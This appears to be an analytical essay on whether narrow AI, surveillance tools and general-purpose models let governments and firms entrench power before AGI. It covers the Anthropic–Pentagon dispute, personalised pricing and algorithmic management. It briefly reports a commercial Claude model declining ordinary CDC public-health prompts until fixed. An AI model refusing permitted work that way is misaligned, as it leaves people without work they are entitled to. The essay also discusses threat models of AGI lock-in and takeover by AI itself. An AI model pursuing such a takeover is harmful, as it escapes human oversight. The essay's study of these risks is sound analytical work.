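Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, studied how the main totalitarian governments had ended for "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter in the 2008 book *Global Catastrophic Risks*. Such governments try to control nearly every part of life. Nazi Germany lost a war, while in the Soviet Union and in China after Mao, later leaders relaxed the system. Caplan therefore thought succession was the great weakness of these regimes, and that free countries made it worse by showing the elite that life could be better.

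A totalitarian government would therefore last much longer if it ruled the whole world and could guarantee loyal successors. Caplan thought biology might one day help with succession, through tests for disloyalty or treatments that kept a leader alive. He gave a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government would arise in the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand, and admitted that the figure involved a lot of guesswork.

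With so few examples, it's hard to say how far the pattern holds. But if Caplan is right, these regimes had largely solved the problem of popular uprisings without facial recognition. Stalin did not need cameras to prevent one. North Korea's ruling family had held power for decades before modern AI existed, and it has also managed succession from father to son to grandson. The technology may help ordinary autocracies more, since mass protests do sometimes topple them.

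### Does lock-in need AGI?

*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) makes the strongest claim for permanence. According to its online summary, AGI would make it feasible to preserve a detailed set of values perfectly and to build institutions that competently pursue them for millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

The argument is that computers can store the founders' aims as digital information, make many copies and correct any errors, so the aims need not drift the way interpretations of a constitution do. AGI systems can then apply them to new cases without aging or adopting different ones. If those systems also do the work of soldiers and police, people inside the society have little means of disrupting the arrangement. The remaining threats would be an outside rival of similar strength or a natural disaster too large to survive.

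They also discuss what has made institutions unstable in the past. For each source of instability they list, the table compares the help a ruler would get from face recognition with the help from AGI that does what the ruler wants.

| What has brought regimes down or changed them | Facial recognition | Obedient AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign intervention | Hardly helps | Helps if no rival has anything comparable |
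| Ageing and death of leaders | Does not help | Could keep pursuing a dead leader's aims |
| Changes that favour new values | Helps to punish people who express them | Could keep the original values and enforce them |
| Internal rebellion | Helps to identify the rebels | Could replace the people who might rebel |

Adding censorship would strengthen the third row of the first column, but the second would stay empty. Narrow tools can help a ruler stay in power for years or decades, but the lock-in that Finnveden and colleagues describe seems to need AGI that reliably pursues the aims its owners give it. If nobody can make AGI that reliable, the values that last may be its own rather than its owners'.

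They argue that such stability is feasible, not that it is likely. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse take the political danger seriously, listing takeover by the people who control superintelligence separately from takeover by the AI itself. They too associate the most extreme concentration of power with very advanced systems.

This weakens the claim that narrow AI could produce permanent tyranny by itself. It is weaker evidence against a more modest version, in which narrow tools only have to keep a ruler in power until AGI arrives in year *g*. A government that has entrenched itself for fifteen years might then use AGI to stay in power permanently. The sooner AGI arrives, the less time facial recognition would need to keep that government in power.

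### The autocrat's calibration dilemma

The link between facial recognition and governments staying in power might also be weaker than it looks. In *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (*Journal of Democracy*, 2026), Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that digital surveillance can silence speech and identify opponents, at least in the short run. They object to the stronger idea that a government can use AI to predict and prevent dissent.

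A system that predicts who is dangerous gives each person something like a score, and someone has to choose the score at which the police act. If the threshold is low, the police harass many harmless people, who may become angry, but if it is high, they miss real opponents. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this the "autocrat's calibration dilemma" and argue that better engineering will not remove it, because serious threats are rare and people change their behaviour when they are watched.

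In *Assoc. Prof. Anastasopoulos*, Anastasopoulos described to Gultasli a hypothetical system that correctly flags 100 threatening people and wrongly flags 100,000 others. If one in a thousand of those wrongly flagged became a serious opponent, the system would create as many opponents as it found. But the other 999 in each thousand might become more frightened and less willing to help anyone who resisted. The argument therefore depends on anger outweighing fear, and in Xinjiang anger apparently did not outweigh fear.

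The trade-off is also much older than AI. A secret policeman with a card index had to decide how much gossip justified an arrest. A more accurate system still makes both kinds of error, but it can make fewer of each, which leaves the ruler better off even though the trade-off remains. To show that AI weakens autocrats, one would need to show that they tend to use it more widely than its accuracy justifies. They may well do so, but that is a claim about how rulers behave and doesn't follow from the mathematics of prediction.

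Anastasopoulos and Lian expect governments to swing between the two errors, tightening control until people react and then loosening it abruptly. They call this "threshold whiplash" and give the end of China's "zero Covid" policy as an example. China's policy did swing this way, but the lockdowns applied to whole neighbourhoods and were mainly a health policy, so we can learn little from their collapse about software that looks for dissidents.

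The interview's other example is from Henan province, where people trying to protest over a banking scandal were labelled Covid-positive, which restricted their movements. Public outrage forced the government to retreat. Anastasopoulos says the labels were meant to stop the protest. If so, they were lies by officials rather than prediction errors, and changing the threshold would not have prevented them. Henan is better evidence that a tool of control can anger people when it is obviously misused.

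Anastasopoulos and Lian also point to China's algorithm registry. Since March 2022, the largest platforms have had to give regulators details of recommendation systems that could affect public opinion, and to update those details when the systems change. They see this as a continual struggle over how much error the state can tolerate. The registry does show that officials worry about how these systems are set. But recommendation systems choose which videos people see, and the police use other systems to decide whom to question.

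### People who hide their views

The critique is most persuasive when it argues that governments receive distorted information. Citizens wear masks, use coded language and move from public posts to private chats. Local officials, whose careers depend on reporting stability, play down signs of trouble. In Xinjiang, the quotas pushed officials to invent suspects instead. In both cases, the records that reach the central government reflect what superiors reward, and a model trained on them learns the distortion.

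Suppose the police begin questioning anyone who uses a foreign messaging app. People who dislike the government delete it, and so do people who like the government and want to avoid trouble. The two groups look the same in the next year's data, and collecting more data of the same kind doesn't help, because it doesn't record what they think of the government.

The political economist Ronald Wintrobe called the general problem the "dictator's dilemma" in 1998. Repression makes people hide their discontent, so the dictator knows less about it and may be less secure. *Is there really a dictator's dilemma?* (Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues, 2026) examines the problem with a formal model and points out that in a sufficiently repressive regime the opposition can't tell how popular the dictator is either. Someone who would march if a hundred thousand others did can't know whether the others would.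 This uncertainty can protect a ruler for years, but it can end quickly if one demonstration is much larger than anyone expected.

Hidden opinions are mainly a problem for prediction. Software can recognise a face in a crowd without any information about the person's beliefs. The findings of *AI-tocracy* therefore largely hold, since police could get much of the measured effect by identifying people who attend protests and deterring others who might.

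*The "Calibration Dilemma"*, an account of the article from Anastasopoulos's university, the University of Georgia, reports a related argument about a "panopticon bluff", named after a prison design in which inmates never know whether a guard is watching. According to this argument, much of AI's power comes from people's belief that it sees everything, so explaining AI's limits would weaken that power. Beraja and colleagues give some reason to doubt that bluff is the whole explanation. If fear of being seen were enough to discourage protest, visible cameras should do so even without facial recognition, but in their data cameras alone did not.

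Anastasopoulos and Lian may still be right about the long run. Bad data, false accusations and evasion could slowly weaken a government's control. But the short run, which they concede, may be all that matters for which danger comes first. If AGI arrives within ten years, a weakness that takes thirty years to bring down a government would come too late to affect the answer.

### Eleven African buyers

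Most of this evidence comes from China, where the ruling party was already secure. Governments with more to fear from voters are buying similar systems. The Institute of Development Studies' *Smart city surveillance in Africa* (2026) examines public surveillance technology, including facial recognition and number-plate readers, in Algeria, Egypt, Kenya, Mauritius, Mozambique, Nigeria, Rwanda, Senegal, Uganda, Zambia and Zimbabwe. Inter Press Service's *Rapid Rise of Smart City Surveillance Tech Across Africa to Spy* (2026) reports that the study found the 11 governments had spent at least $2 billion on it. Chinese companies supplied all 11 countries, according to the South China Morning Post.

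Khalid Bencherif, in an opinion article about the study, gives Nigeria's share as more than $470 million, which would be just under a quarter of the total. He also says that the researchers found little evidence that the cameras reduce crime, and that cameras cluster where opposition parties organise and protests have happened. This placement would be evidence for the second premise, that governments use the tools for control, but not conclusive evidence, because opposition parties often organise in crowded city districts, where police concerned only with theft might also put cameras. The researchers do report that governments used systems sold for public safety to watch opponents and peaceful dissidents.

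Cameras in public places may be a fairly small part of what African governments spend on surveillance. An earlier press release from the Institute of Development Studies, *African nations spending $1bn a year on harmful surveillance of citizens* (2023), gave a much higher rate of spending for just five countries. It counted many kinds of digital surveillance contracts, with suppliers in the United States, Europe and Israel as well as China. Only Nigeria and Zambia appear in both studies.

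Spending also does not show that a government has become harder to remove. Three of the eleven countries have changed governments through elections in recent years. Voters in Zambia defeated their president in 2021, and voters in Mauritius and Senegal voted out their ruling parties in 2024. Some of the systems may have been too new or too badly run to help those in power.

### Bangladesh and Iran

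Revolts put more pressure on a government than elections do. By the summer of 2024 Sheikh Hasina had governed Bangladesh for fifteen years, and her government had an agency for monitoring phones and internet traffic. In July students began protesting against quotas for government jobs. The authorities cut off the internet, and security forces killed hundreds of people. The protests turned into a movement to remove her, and on 5 August she resigned and fled to India.

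Iran's government survived a revolt two years earlier. In September 2022 Mahsa Amini, a 22-year-old woman, died after the morality police arrested her over her headscarf. Protests spread across the country and lasted for months. Security forces killed hundreds of people there too, and several protesters were executed after being sentenced by the courts. By the spring of 2023 the large demonstrations had mostly ended.

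Iran's police announced in April 2023, after the worst of the unrest, that they would use cameras to identify women without headscarves, so the camera campaign can't explain how the government survived the previous winter. The order of events resembles the first finding of *AI-tocracy*, that unrest leads to purchases of facial recognition. Many women also kept appearing in public without headscarves, so the government had survived without winning the obedience it wanted.

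The two countries also differed in many other ways that might matter, above all in whether their armed forces stayed loyal. The Bangladeshi army refused to keep shooting to save Hasina, while Iran's Revolutionary Guards stood by their leaders. With only two cases and so many differences, nobody can tell how much surveillance contributed to either result. Bangladesh also relied mainly on intercepting communications, so its case does not directly test facial recognition.

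Although it is only one case, Bangladesh refutes the idea that wide surveillance is enough to keep a government in power. Hasina's monitoring agency had been working for about a decade when she fell. If its tools were adequate at the start, then *e*, the number of years that entrenchment takes, was more than roughly ten in her case.

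## The United States government, surveillance tools and general-purpose models

The surveillance systems in Xinjiang and Bangladesh belonged to the state. In the United States, local police forces, homeowners' associations and advertising companies collect much of the data, and federal agencies search or buy it. Nobody has had enough staff to read more than a fraction of it. General-purpose models could remove that limit. In 2026, a company that makes such models sued the government after a dispute over what the government could use them for.

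### Plates, faces, purchases and deportations

Flock Safety, an Atlanta company, makes cameras that photograph passing cars. Software reads the number plate and notes features such as colour and make. Police can then look up where a car has been, or receive an alert when it next passes a camera. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) reports that the network operates in more than 6,000 cities. It also connects to national police databases, many of which reportedly contain outdated or wrong entries.

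No federal statute specifically covers plate readers, and state laws differ widely. New Hampshire requires its police to delete a plate record within three minutes unless the plate matches one they are looking for. California forbids its police to share plate records with federal agencies or other states. But many of the cameras are privately owned, and Sania and colleagues describe informal sharing between the owners and police that lets federal agencies work around state law. In 2025 the news site 404 Media reported that an officer in Texas had searched Flock cameras nationwide for a woman who had had an abortion, including cameras in states where abortion is legal. The sheriff said her family feared for her safety.

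Face recognition has even fewer limits. Clearview AI copied billions of photographs from websites and social media, and police use its software to search those photographs for a stranger's face. Immigration agents also have a phone app called Mobile Fortify, supplied by the Japanese company NEC, which compares a person they photograph in the street with pictures the government already holds. No federal statute specifically governs how police use such software. A 2008 Illinois law requires companies to get people's consent before recording their faceprints. In 2022 Clearview settled a lawsuit under that law by agreeing to stop selling its database to most private companies, but it could still sell to federal agencies.

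Agencies also buy data. Many phone apps pass their users' locations to advertisers, and brokers such as Venntel have collected these records and sold them to federal agencies, including those that enforce immigration law. The records carry a device number instead of a name, but the house where a phone spends its nights and the office where it spends its weekdays are usually enough to identify its owner.

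In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled that police generally need a warrant to get a week or more of location records from a phone company. Agencies hold that the ruling does not apply when they buy similar records from data brokers. The Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986 doesn't stop these purchases, because it restricts phone and internet companies, not brokers who got their data from apps. In April 2024 the House of Representatives passed a bill to close this gap, but the Senate did not. In the same month Congress banned brokers from selling Americans' sensitive data to China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, but it did not stop them from selling to American agencies.

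In 2025, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) gave Palantir, an American data-analysis company, a contract worth about $30 million for ImmigrationOS, software to bring records together. ICE wanted it to help choose whom to deport, track people who leave on their own and follow each case until the person has left the country. The Privacy Act of 1974 restricts how agencies share records about people, but it allows "routine uses" that an agency announces in advance. The Act also covers only citizens and lawful permanent residents, so it does not protect many of the people ICE is looking for.

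Most of the tools that the police in Xinjiang used therefore already exist in the United States. But the United States has no common identifier, like Xinjiang's identity number, that links data from plate readers, phone apps and social-media accounts.

### Six systems in six countries

Sania and colleagues compared Flock's network with five other systems, including Xinjiang's policing platform, to learn which features of a system help any kind of government act in an authoritarian way.

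| System | Country | Purpose | A feature that made abuse easier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flock plate readers | United States | Policing | Officers give vague reasons for searches, so audits catch little |
| Live facial recognition vans | United Kingdom | Policing | Operators have wide discretion over what use is proportionate |
| SlimmeCheck | Netherlands | Finding welfare fraud in Amsterdam | It wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants more often |
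| Lavender | Israel | Recommending people in Gaza as military targets | Analysts reportedly spent 20 seconds checking a name |
| Integrated Joint Operations Platform | China | Policing Xinjiang | It pools medical, utility and location records |
| Sfera | Russia | Paying by face on the Moscow metro | Police used it to find protesters |

They followed each system through ten stages: the original idea, its public justification, procurement, design, connection to other systems, testing, launch, oversight, built-in safeguards and present state. At each stage they looked for features that support any of six characteristics of authoritarianism from the political-science literature. These are monopolising force, acting against opponents before they have done anything, shutting minorities out of political life, controlling information (which includes surveillance), removing checks on power, and keeping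 such checks only for show.

Moscow introduced the facial recognition system Sfera so that passengers could pay with their faces. By 2022, the authorities had used it to detain 141 residents for taking part in protests, according to reports that Sania and colleagues cite. Others who had protested in the past said that police arrested them shortly before major holidays, when no protest had begun.

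Sania and colleagues found the same enabling features in democracies and autocracies, in different combinations, although they had expected the features to differ greatly. They also found that the features do not require advanced or accurate AI. Lavender reportedly had an error rate of 10%, and in Xinjiang fairly simple rules determined who was detained. They conclude that people should treat AI-enabled authoritarianism as a present risk that does not depend on anyone building AGI. This supports the first premise of the claim that control through narrow AI comes first, and partly supports the second.

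The finding about regimes is easy to overstate. Sania and colleagues chose systems that used AI for surveillance, policing or control of information and that had enough documentation in English. They then looked only for features that enable abuse and left features that restrain it for later work. Both choices could make the systems look alike across regimes, and the second leaves out the restraints, where one would expect democracies to differ.

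Their own six cases contain hints of such a difference. SlimmeCheck is the only system that officials formally scrapped, after audits found bias and a trial showed it doing worse than the existing method. SlimmeCheck and the British vans are also the only systems whose testing outsiders can learn much about. Bernard (2026), in *Researchers Detail How AI Systems Can Enable Authoritarianism*, noticed another pattern, in which the Chinese and Russian systems stood out for controlling information and repressing people in advance, while empty safeguards were more of a problem in the American and Israeli ones. Six cases are too few to say whether either pattern would hold up. They also can't show how common abuse is, or whether any government became harder to remove.

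Sania and colleagues note that more is publicly known about the technology behind Xinjiang's platform than about Flock's, and suggest that such gaps probably reflect differences in accountability. But outsiders know about the Chinese platform because of leaks and reverse engineering, not because the Chinese government was open about it.

The most original part of the study concerns scattered systems such as Flock's camera network, which has no single owner who can be held accountable. Businesses and neighbourhoods own what their cameras record, few of them have legal training, and Flock cannot detect when a user abuses the system. Sania and colleagues argue that this makes the network hard to dismantle. But individual users can leave easily, as Austin, Texas, and Evanston, Illinois, did in 2025 when they gave up their Flock cameras after public objections, without asking the federal government.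 Even if such a network is hard to abolish, it may be a poor tool for a ruler who wants to stay in power, because thousands of other people can withdraw their part of it.

### Reading what the cameras collect

James Ball is a journalist who worked on the *Guardian*'s reports about Edward Snowden's leaks from the National Security Agency (NSA). The agency's director at the time wanted to "collect it all", and the agency had far more data than it could analyse. In *We’re sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia*, Ball (2026) recalls that when Congress asked what the collection had achieved, the agency could point only to one $8,500 donation to a Somali terrorist group.

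Ball thinks language models remove that limit. In a scenario he invented, residents of an American city organise against immigration raids. Federal agencies use lawfully bought data to attach real names to anonymous accounts. AI-run accounts that have posted like ordinary locals for months get into the residents' private chat groups. By the time anyone marches, a model has analysed the messages, and police can use its output to work out whom to stop and where to find them. Ball argues that every part of this technology already exists and is widely used, though he doesn't claim that any agency has combined the parts.

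The important step is linking records from different sources. Suppose a plate reader records a car at a street corner at ten past seven each morning, a data broker's file shows a phone that stays overnight two streets away, and an anonymous account complains about a broken street light and a dentist who runs late. A database query cannot connect these records because they share no column. A language model can read the complaint, work out which street it probably concerns, and compare it with the other records.

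Models have been fairly good at this kind of inference since at least 2023. That year, Robin Staab and colleagues at ETH Zurich gave several models the comments of 520 Reddit users and asked them to infer personal details such as where each user lived and what they earned. The best model's first guess matched careful human labelling about 85% of the time.

The cost is small too. Suppose an agency holds 20,000 words of posts and records on each of a million people. An analyst who reads 250 words a minute needs 80 minutes per person, so reading everything would take about 670 analysts a year. A small model priced at $1 per million tokens (fragments of words, about four to every three words) could process the same text for roughly $27,000. The sizes and the price are assumptions, but a federal agency could easily afford it even if the true cost were a hundred times higher.

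The model would also make mistakes. If it attached 1% of these people to the wrong account, 10,000 of them would have somebody else's opinions in their files. In Xinjiang such errors probably did little to weaken control. In the United States they would hinder a criminal prosecution, which has to convince a jury, more than immigration detention, which needs no jury. Seth Lazar, a philosopher at Johns Hopkins University, told Ball that individual rights survive for now through "the good fortune of incompetence". Courts and elections also help protect those rights, so his account is too gloomy in general, but it fits the case of the unread data quite well.

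### The demand for "all lawful uses"

Anthropic, a San Francisco company, makes the general-purpose model Claude. Judge Rita Lin recounted the company's dispute with the Pentagon in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon used a version called Claude Gov. Anthropic permitted uses of Claude Gov that it forbids to ordinary customers, such as analysing foreign intelligence and helping with offensive cyber operations. It always prohibited use for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without a person's decision.

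These were only contract terms. Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude, and it could not alter the model or shut it down once the Pentagon had it. If an agency had secretly broken the terms, the company would probably have found out through a leak or not at all. The surveillance term also protected only Americans.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept these two. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered similar wording for every Pentagon contract for AI services. On 24 February he told Anthropic's leaders that their concerns were "understandable", but that other companies had never raised them. He gave them until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If they refused, he would declare the company a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply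 Claude without the restrictions. Lin later remarked that Hegseth would be treating Anthropic as a danger to national security in the first case and as essential in the second.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, refused in public on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and declared that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. The formal papers followed on 3 March. They relied on a memo in which Emil Michael, the official who had been negotiating with Amodei, called the company hostile. On 4 March Michael sent Amodei a new draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

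The Pentagon has said that it doesn't intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). The dispute still matters because of what "lawful" may cover. If agencies are right that they may buy location records without a warrant, then having a model read the records of everyone in a city may be lawful too. An official could sincerely promise to obey the law and still do what most people would call mass surveillance. Amodei made this argument in his emails to Michael, writing that AI changes surveillance "in ways that existing law was not written to address".

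### Two statutes and two rulings

The government had designated Anthropic under two procurement statutes, and Anthropic challenged them in two courts. In late March, Lin blocked the measures before her while the case went on. On 8 April, the federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) refused to do the same. According to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing how the military obtains AI during an active conflict. The two courts also reached opposite final rulings.

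| | District court in California, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| The broadest conduct covered | To "otherwise subvert" a system | To "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Does it require a bad motive? | Yes | No |
| Why the government acted | To punish public criticism | Because of a contract dispute |
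| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation upheld, 2 to 1 |

Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion in Washington, joined by Judge Neomi Rao. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, they held that Anthropic "manipulates" Claude under the statute when it trains the model not to perform certain tasks, whatever its reasons. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority as having "no reason to doubt" the company's "noble intentions" and "no quarrel" with the California court's reading of the narrower statute.

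So the two courts can both be right about the statutes. They disagree much more about why the government acted. Judge Lin pointed to Hegseth's attack on the company's "arrogance", to Michael's complaint about its hostility in the press, and to the government's timing, one day after Amodei's public refusal. The majority in Washington pointed out that the Pentagon had tolerated Anthropic's advocacy for years and acted only when the company rejected a contract term. The timing fits both explanations, because the rejection and the publicity came in the same week.

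Lin seems to have the better explanation for the measures she was judging. A customer who loses a contract dispute can buy elsewhere, so it doesn't need to forbid its other suppliers to have any dealings with the company, as Hegseth's announcement did. The D.C. Circuit was judging a narrower measure, the removal of Claude from the Pentagon's own systems and contracts, which a contract dispute could more easily explain.

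Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "otherwise manipulate" in light of the surrounding words, such as "sabotage", and warned that the majority would let the government label any contractor a supply-chain risk for enforcing a restriction officials dislike. According to National Law Review, even a software company that can cut off a customer for not paying its bill could now count as such a risk.

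Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on 13 October. It argued that the panel had applied a law aimed at hostile foreigners to every contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). On 18 November the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) judged a rehearing likely because the court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The Pentagon's win may therefore not last.

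### Who should set the limits

The Pentagon's best argument is about accountability to voters. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* argues that decisions about war belong to officials accountable to the President and the public, and that a supplier able to withhold or alter a critical technology creates a risk even if it means no harm. Michael claimed in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had expected the Pentagon to telephone them in real time for an exception to one of the two limits. If that is accurate, it is a serious objection, because an officer under attack could have to wait for a company to answer the phone. A company allowed to veto surveillance could also later veto something most voters want.

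Anthropic accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough to choose whom to kill, that surveillance law had fallen behind, and that a company may decline to sell a product for a use it thinks unsafe. It had also offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Anthropic's reply is strong because the argument about accountability justifies only buying from another supplier, which everyone agreed the Pentagon could do, and not punishing the company in its dealings with others.

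Neither argument addresses the gap in the law. The Pentagon trusted the existing rules, most of which were written before anyone could read a million people's records cheaply. Anthropic trusted its contract, but it couldn't see how the Pentagon used Claude and had to rely on the Pentagon to comply. Congress could settle the question by requiring warrants for purchased data, but so far it has not.

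The Pentagon also had a more practical fear, that Claude might fail or refuse at a bad moment. Michael's memo warned of a "black box" with hidden biases or back doors. The government later dropped the claim that Anthropic could tamper with Claude Gov after delivery. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the majority thought it enough that Anthropic trains the model and could in theory supply updates. The majority also cited tasks that Claude had reportedly refused. Lin's order describes one such case from 2025, when the commercial version of Claude declined some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a public-health agency, until Anthropic fixed the problem.

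### Control after the narrow period

Unlike earlier surveillance tools, such as plate readers that photograph every passing car no matter who is looking for it, a general-purpose model can refuse a request if its maker has trained it to, as an official with a conscience sometimes does. The ruling in Washington lets the Pentagon exclude a product because it was trained this way. If the ruling stands, companies that want government contracts will have a good commercial reason to sell models that refuse less.

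Anthropic's refusal did little to limit the government's access to general-purpose AI. OpenAI, a rival, announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break. Anthropic also kept working with the government on Mythos, a newer model. News reports cited by Judge Lin suggest that the NSA began deploying Mythos around April, though Anthropic had offered it for defending computers, not for surveillance.

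The cameras and data brokers have been around for years, and these narrow tools did not prevent American voters from replacing the party in the White House in both 2020 and 2024. If controlling a country like the United States also requires a tool that can read and connect what the cameras collect, then *s*, the year in which adequate tools exist, is closer to 2025 than to 2015. That leaves less time for entrenchment before AGI. But much of the slow work of collecting data is already done, so *e* may be shorter than for a government starting from nothing.

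So human control could come before a takeover by general AI, but through general-purpose models rather than narrow ones. These models are not AGI, and a government could use them to tighten its hold well before AGI arrives. But it would depend on systems it cannot fully inspect. The government's lawyers conceded in the California case that Claude is no riskier than any other "black box" model, and the Pentagon will replace Claude with another such model.

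## Personalised pricing and algorithmic management in firms

Companies supply many of the tools that governments use for surveillance, and they also use AI on their own customers and staff. A company has no police, so its power over people comes mostly from the prices it sets and its ability to fire workers.

### Estimating what a buyer will pay

Personalised pricing, which its critics call surveillance pricing, means charging a customer a price that depends on data about that customer. A storewide sale and a taxi firm's higher fares in the rain are not personalised pricing, because they change the price for everyone.

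Suppose ten people want a digital map that costs the seller nothing to copy. The first values it at $1, the second at $2, and so on up to $10. If everyone must pay the same price, the seller can do no better than charging $5. Six people buy, and the seller earns $30. The buyer who would have paid $10 gains $5 of value, the next gains $4, and the six together gain $15. If the seller instead charges each person exactly what the map is worth to them, all ten buy, the seller earns $55, and the buyers gain nothing.

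Of the seller's extra $25, $15 comes from people who would have bought the map anyway and $10 from the four for whom $5 was too much. Defenders of personalised pricing point to extra sales like these, and more people do get the map. In this case, though, the four pay all that the map is worth to them, so they are no better off for having it.

Real sellers know much less. If the seller can tell only whether a person values the map above $5, it will charge the upper five people $6 and the lower five $3. It then sells eight copies, earns $39 and leaves the buyers with $13. With this rough information, the seller earns 30% more and the buyers as a group lose only $2, while two of the lower five are better off.

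To estimate what each shopper is willing to pay, a seller can vary its prices and record how many people buy at each. It then looks for differences between shoppers, such as location, past purchases or a habit of sorting products by price. A statistical model, which is an ordinary kind of narrow AI, uses these differences to estimate the chance that a particular shopper will buy at each price, and the software picks the price with the highest expected revenue. If a shopper has an 80% chance of buying at $5 and a 60% chance at $7, the seller can expect $4.00 from the lower price and $4.20 from the higher, so the software shows her $7.

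Companies already test prices on grocery shoppers. In December 2025 the campaign group Consumer Reports and two partners published an investigation of the delivery service Instacart. Nearly 400 volunteers had shopped for the same baskets from the same shops at the same time. IBTimes UK's *New York Just Banned Shops From Charging You More* (2026) reports that 74% of the items had at least two prices, and that one box of crackers in Seattle had five. The gap reached 23% for some products, according to Consumer Reports (2026). Instacart replied that these were random tests, and soon ended them. If the tests were random, nobody paid more because of who they were, but sellers also learn from random tests what prices shoppers will accept.

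### The findings of January 2025

In July 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer and competition law, ordered eight companies to explain the pricing tools they sell. Six months later its staff published their first findings in the *FTC Surveillance Pricing 6(b) Study* (2025), based on documents from six of the companies, including Mastercard, Accenture and McKinsey. Together the six had at least 250 clients, including grocers, clothes shops and online casinos.

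Some of the tools set prices for a whole group of stores, while others track individual shoppers. These can record how far a shopper scrolls and whether she highlights a product's name with the mouse, then combine this with her purchases and data from brokers. Some tools reorder search results without changing prices. The staff gave the example of a shopper profiled as a new parent, who might see more expensive baby thermometers first. If she chose fast delivery for infant formula, the retailer might infer that she was in too much of a hurry to care about price. In another example, a pharmacy withholds a discount from its regular customers because they will buy anyway.

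Several of the companies claimed that their tools raised clients' revenue by 2–5%, and several claimed margin increases of 1–4%. Sellers have reason to exaggerate, but even these gains are much smaller than the 83% that perfect knowledge brought the map seller. This suggests that present tools estimate valuations rather badly or that competition limits what shops can do with them. Still, for a grocer that keeps two cents of each dollar as profit, one more cent would raise profit by half.

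Lina Khan, then chair of the FTC, said in an agency press release that retailers "frequently" use personal information to set tailored prices, but its staff had not measured how often. The law firm BCLP pointed out in *Will This Be on the Exam?* (2025) that the staff's use cases were all hypothetical. Some of the six companies also disputed that their tools set individual prices, and the staff did not suggest that anyone had broken the law. The findings are therefore good evidence that the tools exist and sell well, but weaker evidence of how shops use them.

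### Laws against personalised prices

States have acted anyway. Maryland banned the practice in food shops and grocery delivery in April 2026, and Connecticut banned it for retailers and delivery services in June, according to Mondaq's *The Price Isn’t Right* (2026). New Jersey's July law covers only groceries, but it is the first to let customers sue. It takes effect in August 2027, according to Mondaq's *New Jersey Enacts First-In-The-Nation Private Right Of Action For Surveillance Pricing* (2026). New York's legislature passed a ban covering the whole economy in early June, but the governor had not signed it by the end of July, according to *How State Actions Are Reshaping Surveillance Pricing Risk* (Kallen, Auty and Sebastian, 2026).

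Maryland's law is easy to get around. It bans shops from using personal data to set higher prices but, as Consumer Reports points out, it doesn't define the normal price they would be compared with. The map seller could list the map at $10, give nine people discounts of different sizes and still collect the full $55. The law also exempts loyalty schemes, and only the state's attorney general can enforce it, and must first give the company 45 days to fix the problem.

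### Software that manages workers

Algorithmic management is the use of software to do part or all of a manager's job. In a warehouse, the software might forecast the day's orders, set how many people to call in and send each worker to the next shelf. Every scan of an item records who picked it and when, so the software can calculate each worker's rate and the length of each pause. If a worker stays below the target for long enough, the software drafts a warning, and after several warnings it recommends dismissal.

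Amazon has used a system much like this. In 2019 the news site The Verge published a letter from an Amazon lawyer about a warehouse in Baltimore. According to the letter, the software tracked each worker's productivity and generated warnings and dismissals automatically, and Amazon had dismissed about 300 people there for low productivity in roughly a year. Amazon said that supervisors could override the system.

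The broadest recent evidence is a 2025 survey by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, of more than 6,000 mid-level managers in the United States, Japan and four European countries. ITPro's *California bans firing by 'robo boss'* (2026) reports that 90% of the American managers said they had at least one algorithmic management tool, against 79% in Europe and 40% in Japan. American firms were also more likely than European ones to use the tools to monitor or evaluate workers. However, the OECD's definition is broad enough to include shift-planning software that contains no AI. The survey asked only managers, and it can't show how many workers lost their jobs because of a score.

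National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* (2026) describes a possible error, in which software that reads timecards reports an employee as chronically absent when she is on legally protected leave. Something similar may have happened at Meta, where employees alleged that biased AI tools had selected for redundancy a disproportionate number of people who had taken medical leave, according to Engadget's *California's new law bans companies from relying on AI to fire workers*.

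### California's law on dismissal

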